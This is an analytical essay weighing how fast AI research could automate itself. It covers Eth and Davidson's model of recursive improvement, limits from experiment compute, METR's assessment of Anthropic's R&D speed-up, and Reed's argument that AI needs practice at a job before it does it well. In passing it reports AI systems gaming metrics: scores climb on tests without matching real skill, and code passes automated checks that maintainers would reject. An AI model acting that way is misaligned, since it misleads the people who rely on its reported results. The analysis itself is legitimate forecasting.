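Developers can use measures of this kind to see whether a model has improved in general, but not whether it has become a better negotiator or doctor. Patel also cites a study he ran with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, which compared public training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the gain from data came from filtering it and generating it artificially, which AI researchers can do without expertise in any other field. This supports Patel's argument, but only for pretraining. The later stage, in which models learn by trial and error, depends on training environments that human experts often have to help build.

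### When the loop speeds up

Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Progress could then accelerate, because better software produces more and better researchers. It could also slow down, because people and machines find the easy improvements first. Eth and Davidson describe the balance with a single number, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort:

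S ∝ Eʳ

S is software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that a given set of chips can do. E is the field's total research effort so far. If E rises from 100 to 200 researcher-years and software becomes four times as efficient, S has doubled twice while E has doubled once, so r is 2.

To double S, E has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But the workforce has also doubled, because the same chips now run twice as many automated researchers. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers gives the change in time:

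time for next doubling ÷ time for last doubling = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes the same amount of time. Each doubling is quicker than the last if r is above 1 and slower if r is below 1. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes three months.

| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Total for ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
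| 2 | 2.1 months | 0.8 months | 4 days | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 2.7 months | 1.9 months | 1.1 months | 19 months |
| 1 | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 4.0 months | 9.8 months | 43 months | 160 months |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. At r = 2 that takes less than a year, and at r = 0.7 it takes more than 13 years. If the trend in the top row continued, it would reach infinitely many doublings soon after the tenth month, which can't happen. Some physical limit would lower r first, though nobody knows how much progress would come before that.

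Over a single year, the starting speed can matter as much as r. In the example, a year brings about five doublings at r = 1.2 and about three at r = 0.7, a much smaller gap than between the totals in the table. If the first doubling takes one month instead, even r = 0.7 produces a roughly 30-fold gain within the year, according to Eth and Davidson. In another of their cases, r is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days. Progress slows with each doubling, but the loop still achieves about five years of progress at today's rate. Whether the loop is speeding up or slowing down therefore does not by itself determine whether AGI arrives within a year.

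The starting speed of software progress is itself a guess. Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months in 2025, midway between estimates of about eight months for training models and four for running them. They suppose that automated researchers might cut the doubling time to a month or two.

Eth and Davidson estimate very roughly that chips, spending and software together were doubling the capacity of leading AI systems about six times a year, so the six years of progress that Patel compresses into one would take 36 doublings. In the same model, fitting these into a year without new chips would require the first doubling to take no more than about three and a half months at r = 2, 40 days at r = 1.2 or ten days at r = 1. At r = 0.7, it would have to take a few minutes. Patel's claim is therefore reasonable if r is comfortably above 1,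 and very hard to defend if r is well below 1.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research by comparing the growth of human research effort with the growth in efficiency. Eth and Davidson collect the published estimates, most of which come from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 |
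| Linear programming (optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

The figure for computer vision is the most relevant to current AI, but its 90% range is 0.8 to 2.4, so the true value could be below or above 1. Epoch's preliminary internal analysis suggested a value at least as high for language models. Eth and Davidson then raise the estimate, perhaps twofold, for improvements made after pretraining, and perhaps twofold again for new abilities that efficiency figures don't measure. Their resulting best guess is about 1 to 4.

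Much of that range depends on the adjustments, which are judgements. The underlying data have problems too. Epoch estimated research effort by counting the people who wrote papers, which misses changes in the researchers' quality and equipment. Its computer vision figure is based on the compute needed to train a model, but the size of an automated workforce depends on the compute needed to run one. The solvers, the linear programs and the chess programs mostly don't use neural networks. Eth and Davidson's own figure of about 4 for algorithms in general is weaker still, because it divides a 28% yearly gain in efficiency by roughly 7% yearly growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates.

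r may also not stay at its past value. It has to fall to zero at the physical limit, and it may no longer be above 1 when AI takes over the research. Eth and Davidson think there may be a lot of room left for improvement. On common estimates, the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a person reaches productive adulthood after about 10²⁴ operations, while the largest training runs in early 2025 used close to 10²⁶. If those brain estimates are about right, a system that learned as efficiently as a person would need about a hundredth of the computing power used in those runs. This is a reason to expect several more doublings, but it doesn't show how hard they would be to find.

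Others read the record less favourably. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, though he adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion summarises, find that each unit of AI progress has required more resources than the last, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This trend alone doesn't rule out an accelerating loop, since each doubling takes more effort than the last even at r = 2. Acceleration depends on whether the required effort rises faster than the automated workforce grows, and Naam disagrees with Eth and Davidson about this.

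Some forecasts assume one side of that disagreement. Lifland and colleagues include a simple model by Davidson that puts superintelligence about a year away, but only if software improvements alone can keep the loop accelerating.

### Ideas need testing

The biggest objection within this framework is that research requires computing power as well as researchers. Researchers have to test each idea, usually by training a model, and the computing power for these tests is scarce. A developer with a million automated researchers and the same chips as before might have far more ideas than it could test.

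Economists would ask how easily labour can replace compute. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a company will use about σ% more of it per researcher. A simple formula for research output, R, which gives labour L and compute K equal weight, is:

R = (½Lᵖ + ½Kᵖ)^(1/p), where σ = 1/(1 − p)

How much extra researchers (L) increase output when the number of chips (K) stays the same depends heavily on σ. If L rises 100-fold and σ = 2, output rises about 30-fold, because researchers can make up for most of the missing chips. At σ = 1, the formula becomes √(L × K), and output rises tenfold. At σ = 0.5, output doesn't quite double, and no number of extra researchers could more than double it.

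In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ, which measures how easily researchers and compute can substitute for each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The result depended heavily on how they measured research compute. When they counted raw operations, σ was about 2.6, implying that researchers could readily replace chips. When they counted how many near-frontier-size experiments the compute could run, σ was about zero, implying that researchers could hardly replace chips.

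The difference comes from the growth in model size. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies bought far more of it per researcher, which looks as if computing power easily substitutes for researchers. But the leading models grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher. If the two were good substitutes, companies should have cut back on such experiments and relied more on staff, but on Whitfill and Wu's second measure they hardly did.

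So the result depends on whether useful experiments have to get bigger as the best models do. Data from four companies can't settle that, especially as outsiders have to estimate much of their spending. The data also come from years when people did the research. Automation would change the ratio of labour to compute far more than it changed in the sample, and an elasticity that held for moderate changes might not hold for a 100,000-fold one.

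Eth and Davidson's main reply is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run GPT-3-sized experiments. In the middle case, σ = 1, doubling only the automated workforce raises output by a factor of √2 instead of 2, so r has to exceed 2 for the loop to accelerate. If better software also doubles the number of experiments that fit on the chips, both inputs double and the threshold returns to 1. Eth and Davidson's best guess for r is 1 to 4, which is at or above the threshold of 1 but falls on both sides of 2.

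The reply works only if small experiments stay informative. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that when the best model is "GPT-12-sized", a trial on something like GPT-3 may reveal little, and researchers may need to train something like a GPT-10. But OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. That is good evidence that developers can forecast how a familiar method will scale, but weaker evidence that they can do so for a new method, which may help small models and do nothing for large ones.

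Automated researchers could also waste less computation by catching bugs before a run begins, stopping it as soon as the answer is clear and comparing each result with every earlier one. They might concentrate on work that needs few chips, such as better prompts, fine-tuning and the software that lets a model use tools. Eth and Davidson even suggest that automated researchers might abandon machine learning for systems designed by hand. That would reverse a decades-long trend in which methods that used more computation did better, although Eth and Davidson point out that computation was getting cheaper during that time while researchers weren't. The savings from avoiding bugs and badly designed trials are much more plausible, but a developer can make them only once.

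*AI 2027* already accounts for this objection. In its scenario, OpenBrain has 300,000 AI researchers, each better than any human and thinking 50 times as fast, but they speed up progress by a factor of only about 50 because they are short of compute for experiments. The objection defeats the scenario only if the true speed-up would be much smaller than that.

### How long each round takes

A better algorithm doesn't improve the workforce until a developer has used it, and for many improvements this means training a new model. The r model leaves out this delay. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from Forethought, argues that the time taken to go around the loop is pivotal and neglected. Progress can approach infinity in a finite time, as some models predict, only if that interval rapidly approaches zero. Otherwise, growth can still be faster than exponential, but progress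 stays finite at any given time.

In the earlier example with r = 2, the tenth doubling took four days. If training time meant that no doubling could take less than a month, the first ten would take nearly 14 months instead of 10, and each later one would take a month. With r = 1.2, this minimum wouldn't affect the first ten doublings, since even the tenth takes slightly more than a month. A minimum training time therefore slows the most explosive versions of the fast view but barely affects the moderate ones.

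Eth and Davidson expect efficiency gains to also shorten training runs. A developer whose algorithm is twice as efficient can train an equally good model in half the time, but it can't use the same gain to train a larger one. Each time, the company would have to choose between finishing the next model sooner and improving it more. Changes to prompts and tools don't require this choice, because they take effect without a new training run.

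### From better software to every profession

If r is well above 1, experiments continue to need little compute and training runs get shorter, the model predicts a very large rise in S. Once AI does the research, Eth and Davidson count an improvement as a doubling of software if it helps further AI research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. S therefore doesn't measure general competence. After ten doublings, a developer's AI workforce could be about 1,000 times as productive at improving AI without ever having done other kinds of work well, such as drafting a contract that a client would sign.

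The model also doesn't show how many doublings separate an automated AI researcher from AGI. Ten is just an example. If r = 0.7 and the first doubling takes three months, three doublings could take little more than a year, while 30 would take thousands of years without new chips.

Patel accepts that current systems are narrow. GPT-6, he says, "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". He argues that AGI could still follow, because GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at basically everything and he expects another advance of that size to be just as broad. The precedent is fair, but the six years between those models also brought far more chips and a great deal of new data from people. A single year of software research would have to make equally broad progress with far fewer additional chips and much less new data.

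Davidson's route to AGI depends on automated researchers finding a far more efficient learning algorithm than today's, which he expects them to do. He argues in Transformer that such an algorithm must be possible because a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. He thinks an AI that had used it to master many kinds of digital work would need only a small sample of human tasks to confirm that the algorithm works elsewhere. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, doubts that automated researchers would get that far so quickly. He argues that running a research programme or a huge computing cluster also takes experience, much of which exists only in people's heads. He told Transformer that inventing a new paradigm is probably "precisely the kind of thing" at which even a very good automated researcher would be weaker. If he is right, the shortage of experience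 would slow automated AI research itself, before any system had tried to learn law or medicine.

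## Is AI research speeding up as the fast view predicts?

Until late 2026, outsiders had to judge the speed of AI research from released models and from what companies said about themselves. METR then spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up.

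If METR is right, AI is already speeding up the research that improves it, as the fast view predicts. But research can double in speed and then stop accelerating, and faster progress on well-specified tasks may not carry over to the rest of expert work.

### What METR measured

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, records of how much code staff produced, and internal surveys. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. It did not pay METR but gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

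The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explainer, describes Anthropic's version as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare people who sat different tests. In the standard form, a model with capability C, taking a benchmark of difficulty D, has an expected score of:

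1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The constant a sets how sharply scores rise with capability on that benchmark. The expected score is 50% if C equals D, and 88% if C is 20 points above D and a is 0.1. A program chooses the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests. The index can also keep rising after models master the older benchmarks, provided somebody adds harder ones.

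METR plotted these scores against time and fitted one straight line up to October 2025 and another after it. The second line is 1.9 times as steep as the first, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By this measure, Anthropic made as much progress in the year to October 2026 as in the two years before. METR also considered the interviews and evidence that Anthropic did not let it publish. It judges the overall speed-up to be around two times, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

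METR did not expect this result. In its summary, METR explains that a marked acceleration would be surprising because returns diminish and progress depends heavily on computing power, so other inputs would have to grow a great deal to cause one. Its staff still disagreed after seeing the evidence, but most of those on the project settled on roughly a doubling.

### How firm is the doubling?

The confidence interval covers only the noise around one method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it varied the method, and that it got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understate how good its models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The first explanation would suggest that the true speed-up is smaller than 1.9.

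The estimate depends as much on the slow period as on the fast one. The newer line rises by about 29 points a year, so the older one must have risen by about 15. If Anthropic's normal rate had been 20 points a year, the same recent progress would be a speed-up of only 1.45 times. METR lists an unusually slow period between 2023 and 2025 as one reason it may have overestimated the acceleration.

The estimated speed-up also depends on which models are counted. Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports it publishes with new models, gave lower figures a few weeks earlier. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and the card for Haiku 5.5 at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using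 AI to speed up its own development?* says that Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at released models could reasonably see a single jump in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, but no other change of pace.

That possibility matters because a jump may not happen again. A company that moves to a larger kind of model may gain several points at once and then keep improving at its old rate. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and a separate line afterwards. The unreleased models rule out a jump with no later acceleration, but a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits quite well.

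| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, all developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR, across other methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| dprkay, after a jump at Mythos | 1.63 |

All six estimates indicate that progress got faster, but they rely on much the same data, so they are weaker evidence than six independent measurements would be. They fit a speed-up of about 1.5 times nearly as well as a full doubling.

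Another problem, METR warns, is that AECI concentrates on tasks with easily verified results, which are also the easiest tasks to train on. High scores on them can exaggerate a model's usefulness, even in programming. METR's *Research notes* record a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automatic tests in the popular benchmark SWE-bench Verified. AECI could also understate usefulness, since METR says the index has sometimes grown more slowly than models' effects in the real world. METR is less certain about the acceleration on broader and less well-defined work, where the argument from practice applies most.

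### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic is now progressing at twice its old rate, it would be progressing at about 1.2 times that rate without help from its own models.

METR reached this conclusion partly by ruling out other explanations. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but cannot account for how long it has lasted. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

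The steeper line begins in October 2025 and stays straight, so this explanation requires the original causes to have faded at about the same rate as AI's contribution grew. That may have happened, and the data are too sparse to show a gentle curve. But a new training method can raise the rate of progress for longer than Rodriguez allows. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of four public measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. On Epoch's own capabilities index, progress after April 2024 was about 90% faster than before. That faster pace lasted, and it began before AI systems could do much research.

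Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, raises another possibility. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but researchers also need computing power for experiments. If AI made each researcher more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to give researchers more chips to test their additional ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

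software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If labour (including AI's contribution) and R&D compute both double, software progress also doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Applying that split to METR's 80% would attribute about 44% of the acceleration to AI's labour, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that the share is below half.

The formula also gives an estimate of how much AI would have had to contribute if experiment compute had not helped. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from earlier in 2026, attributes perhaps 60–80% of AI progress to better algorithms and most of the rest to larger training runs and more data. To speed up overall progress by 80% through algorithms alone, AI would have to make them improve 2 to 2.3 times as fast. With the same chips for experiments, that would take about 3.5 to 4.7 times as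 much research labour. Such an increase is possible, but it is a lot to expect from systems that still work mainly as assistants.

Tadepalli infers that Anthropic increased its R&D compute because it had an incentive to, and outsiders can't check whether it did. Someone could also reply that if Anthropic bought more chips because AI made its researchers more productive, then AI caused that part of the acceleration too. This is a reasonable way to explain the past year, but it is less helpful for predicting the next one, because a developer can copy an automated researcher in seconds but has to buy chips, which someone has to manufacture.

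### Why staff estimates are weak evidence

Anthropic's employees report far larger effects. In informal Slack polls, those using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, they had reported about half that. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought, and because faster employees don't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

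An employee may well finish a task in a twelfth of the time, but the work that AI doesn't speed up still limits her total output. She will also use AI for things she would never have bothered to do by hand, such as a tidy chart for every minor result, and these are worth much less to the company than the hours they would once have taken. Even if AI multiplied all of Anthropic's research labour by 12, Greenblatt's formula implies that software would improve only about four times as fast without more chips. If software makes up 70% of progress, overall progress would be about three times as fast.

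Redwood Research examined an earlier claim of this kind in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Taken literally, a fourfold gain means that AI is as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood Research considered that very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Both pieces predate METR's November report, which suggests that such estimates were too low for the models Anthropic had by October. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026.

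People can also be wrong about whether AI speeds them up. In 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. It made them 19% slower, but afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

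That result is out of date as a measure of AI's usefulness, because the trial used models from early 2025. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that newer models seem to speed developers up. But METR could no longer measure the effect reliably with the same design, because developers opted out. If those who refuse to work without AI are the ones it helps most, a trial of everybody else will underestimate the benefit. The original trial is still good evidence that self-reports are unreliable, because the developers misjudged even the direction of the effect on work they had just finished.

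Anthropic had relied on self-reports before. Its February 2026 risk report cited a survey of 16 employees. In a review that May, METR doubted that the survey showed much, citing the small sample, the coarse questions, the way Anthropic framed them, and METR's own earlier difficulty in getting accurate answers to similar questions.

Counting output avoids some of these problems. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa argued in July that, on standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone had more than doubled what each researcher could do. In a simple case where coding has a weight of one third in a researcher's output and everything else has two thirds, eight times as much code only doubles output (8^(1/3) = 2). If coding has a weight of one half, output is 2.8 times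 as high.

The calculation assumes that a line of code in 2026 is as useful and concise as one from before 2025. AI-written code is often longer than it needs to be, and if half of it were padding, the true increase would be fourfold and the first result would fall to about 1.6. Kwa (2026) also notes that others at METR disagree with him and that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did.

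METR has since tried an experiment that might avoid both self-reports and refusals. In a pilot it described on 30 November, participants had eight hours of working time to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Since nobody has to work without AI, people have less reason to drop out. The design can show how much more a newer model helps than an older one, though only on a task where success means a shorter running time.

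### Research that AI leads

Anthropic also tracks how much research its models do with little help. It said in September that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, with people still supervising. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so their mistakes about what counts as leading could affect the figure.

A share of 26% is too small to explain a doubling by itself. Suppose it means 26% of the hours people would otherwise have spent, AI cuts those hours to zero, and everything else takes as long as before. Staff could then do 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as much. Most of the gain in a doubling would have to come from AI's help with the other 74%. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, which is that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. However, METR saw signs that AI working alone would soon play a larger role.

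OpenAI described a similar stage in *Research acceleration* that September. It said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. But people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, after a one-year timeline would end.

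These measures are hard to compare. Anthropic's is the share of research that its models lead, OpenAI's is the length of task that an agent can handle, and METR's is how fast finished models improve. The first two could rise a good deal without much effect on the third if the tasks that AI took over were not the ones holding research up.

### Anthropic's threshold and the missing evidence

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links safety measures to what its models can do, sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and automated research, rather than more computing power or other inputs, must be a plausible cause.

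In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less definite, with a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a value of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

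The uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, believes that Anthropic has crossed it. In its filing to sell shares, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

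The public can't check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and he promised a separate report with Anthropic's analysis of its pace.

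Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the unpublished evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. It may, but METR also says that much of the unpublished evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it. METR's judgement probably deserves some weight beyond the published benchmarks, because METR saw far more than anyone else outside the company and hadn't expected the result. The 80% figure deserves less trust than the estimate of the speed-up, because readers can't examine the calculation or most of the data.

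Anthropic has mixed incentives in reporting a speedup. It was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors might like to hear that its research had doubled in speed. But crossing its own threshold also brings stricter security and monitoring, and its chief executive was then asking the industry to slow down.

### Can the acceleration continue?

METR considered limits on new algorithms, on computing power for training and experiments, and on data, and found no sign of a significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. METR knew the objection about compute well, because Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the report, had found in an earlier paper with Wu that a shortage of compute for experiments might severely limit an automated workforce. METR's finding counts against the claim that such a shortage is about to halt progress at Anthropic.

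METR's finding about bottlenecks is one of its less secure findings. METR says its understanding of them changed several times as it received more detail, and that it isn't confident in its present view. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind the finding. And even if no bottleneck stops a developer's progress, one could still keep it from accelerating further.

The fast view requires AI's contribution to grow faster than improvements get harder to find, and METR's published graph can't show whether that is happening at Anthropic. A self-sustaining acceleration should make the line steeper and steeper, but METR fits a single constant rate to the period since October 2025, though it mentions signs that some growth rates have risen again recently. Epoch tried curves that bend upwards continuously, but found that two separate straight lines best predicted progress in its public data. The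 evidence so far therefore fits an occasional step up in speed at least as well as a continuing acceleration, though one year is a short time to tell them apart.

METR's report only partly answers Naam's earlier estimate, from September 2026, that the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. METR's data from unreleased models show that progress inside a leading developer was faster than the public record suggested. This counts against the conclusion, drawn from released models, that nothing unusual was happening. But Anthropic's chips, spending and staff have also been growing. Refuting Naam would require showing that progress would stay as fast if those inputs stopped growing, which METR did not try to measure.

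Before they reported on Anthropic, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, another METR author, wrote a METR note in July 2026 introducing *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The paper models how AI might accelerate AI research and whether the feedback could become strong enough to sustain itself. The November report supplies some of the measurements such a model needs, including a rate of progress and a guess at AI's contribution. But it doesn't give a public estimate of how fast improvements are getting harder to find, and without one, we can't tell from a doubling whether the feedback could sustain itself.

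### Research without people

A self-sustaining loop would also need AI to do the parts of research that people still do. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

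Two papers are a very small sample, and Anthropic has trained several better models since. The authors may also have used their own approach as the standard for judging the agents. Still, METR's later and much larger investigation doesn't contradict the result. McCandlish summarises METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. In October 2026, Anthropic appeared to be making about twice as much progress per year as before, but it was still some way from having a superhuman AI researcher, which would let it do without its human researchers.

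## Must an AI practise a job before it can do it well?

Even a superhuman AI researcher would have to learn law, medicine and management before it counted as an AGI. Davidson expects this to go quickly once automated researchers find a more efficient learning algorithm. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that it will be slow however good the algorithm is, because a datacentre has no supply of the problems that lawyers, doctors and managers learn from. His argument has five steps:

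1. People and machines get good at most things only by practising them.
2. For most jobs, AI companies have no record of that practice, and often nobody does.
3. An AI that learns more from each example still learns nothing from examples that don't exist.
4. Simulations and AI-made data can't supply the missing practice.
5. General competence therefore has to wait until AI systems have worked throughout the economy, or until AI companies have rebuilt parts of the economy for themselves.

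The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people make it their target. Reed expects AI systems that improve in isolation to score higher and higher on tests without getting better at the work the tests are meant to measure.

Reed's conclusion is about superintelligence in every field, a much higher standard than AGI. He could be right that no isolated system will soon run a large company better than any person, but AGI could still arrive early if ordinary professional competence takes far less practice. His argument also does little to rule out automated AI research because, as he acknowledges, an AI company is its own customer for code.

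Others had made parts of this case before. In a 2017 essay on the intelligence explosion, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that intelligence is always specialised for some situation and that most human ability comes from the surrounding civilisation. He concluded that a better brain would not by itself set off an explosion. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that AI would have to learn mainly from its own interactions with the world, because human writing can teach it only so much. But they expected this to carry AI well beyond human ability. Someone can therefore think that AI needs experience without thinking that the experience will take long to get.

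### Does skill carry over?

Current models' abilities are very uneven. Reed points out that AI could beat Stanford law graduates on the bar exam while still losing at noughts and crosses. He thinks models get good at whatever developers let them practise, rather than building up a single general ability. He cites Mechanize, a company where one engineer typically spends a week building a training environment that fixes one failure in a leading model.

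AI companies also spend as if their models needed a lot of targeted practice. Their spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, according to the publication Transformer. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

This is good evidence that practice helps, but weaker evidence that nothing else would help. Law firms train new graduates even though a general education makes those graduates much easier to train. A developer might buy a thousand environments because they are the cheapest way to improve this year's model, or because even the thousandth helps with tasks that no environment covers.

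*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on a test of the same name, makes the stronger claim that today's reasoning models can automate a field if the underlying model knows enough about it and the field offers exact feedback on what is correct. Human reasoning, it says, "is *not* bound by domain knowledge". That overstates the difference. A brilliant physicist would reason badly about a pension dispute until she had learned some pension law, though she would probably need a few weeks of reading rather than practice on thousands of graded disputes.

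Reasoning models are the best-known evidence that an AI may not need to practise a job before doing it well. Developers first built them for mathematics and code, but they turned out to be useful far beyond those fields. OpenAI's o1 and o3 also made the first real progress on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that models trained only to predict text had failed to solve.

However, this could have happened in two ways. A training method can work in many fields while each field still needs its own practice, as with AlphaZero, or practice in one field can make a model better at another. The fast view needs a good deal of the second kind of transfer, because such transfer would let a model start a new job already fairly competent.

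Researchers can measure how well skill in one area carries over to others by training a model only on mathematics and then testing it on other tasks. Huan, Li and colleagues did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They first compared more than 20 publicly available reasoning models and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had not improved much elsewhere. They then trained one model on mathematics alone, using different methods. The gains carried over well to other kinds of task when the model learned by trial and error, but it often lost some of its general ability when it learned by imitating worked solutions.

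Reed says he has seen no compelling evidence that reinforcement learning generalises, but this result is at least some evidence that it does. However, the other tasks were also short tests, such as science questions and coding problems. A model could get better at all of them through habits such as checking its own work, which would help a lawyer but wouldn't teach her what a particular judge finds persuasive. The first step of Reed's argument is therefore too strong if it means that a model can't improve at anything it hasn't practised. It is still plausible that expert performance needs some practice in the job, as it does for people.

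### Writing about a job and doing it

Pretraining gives a model an enormous amount of writing about work, but Reed thinks this is the wrong kind of data for most jobs. Textbooks, advice and commentary describe the work, so a model trained to predict them learns to produce more descriptions. Learning to predict every word of a presidential biography, for example, would not teach a model how to win the presidency. Reed compares this approach to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

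Reed's example is Dominion, a card game with plenty of strategy advice online. A model that has read the advice can write about the game convincingly, but Reed says Claude isn't very good at the game itself. Its training rewarded advice that looks good, but a strategy that sounds sensible may still lose.

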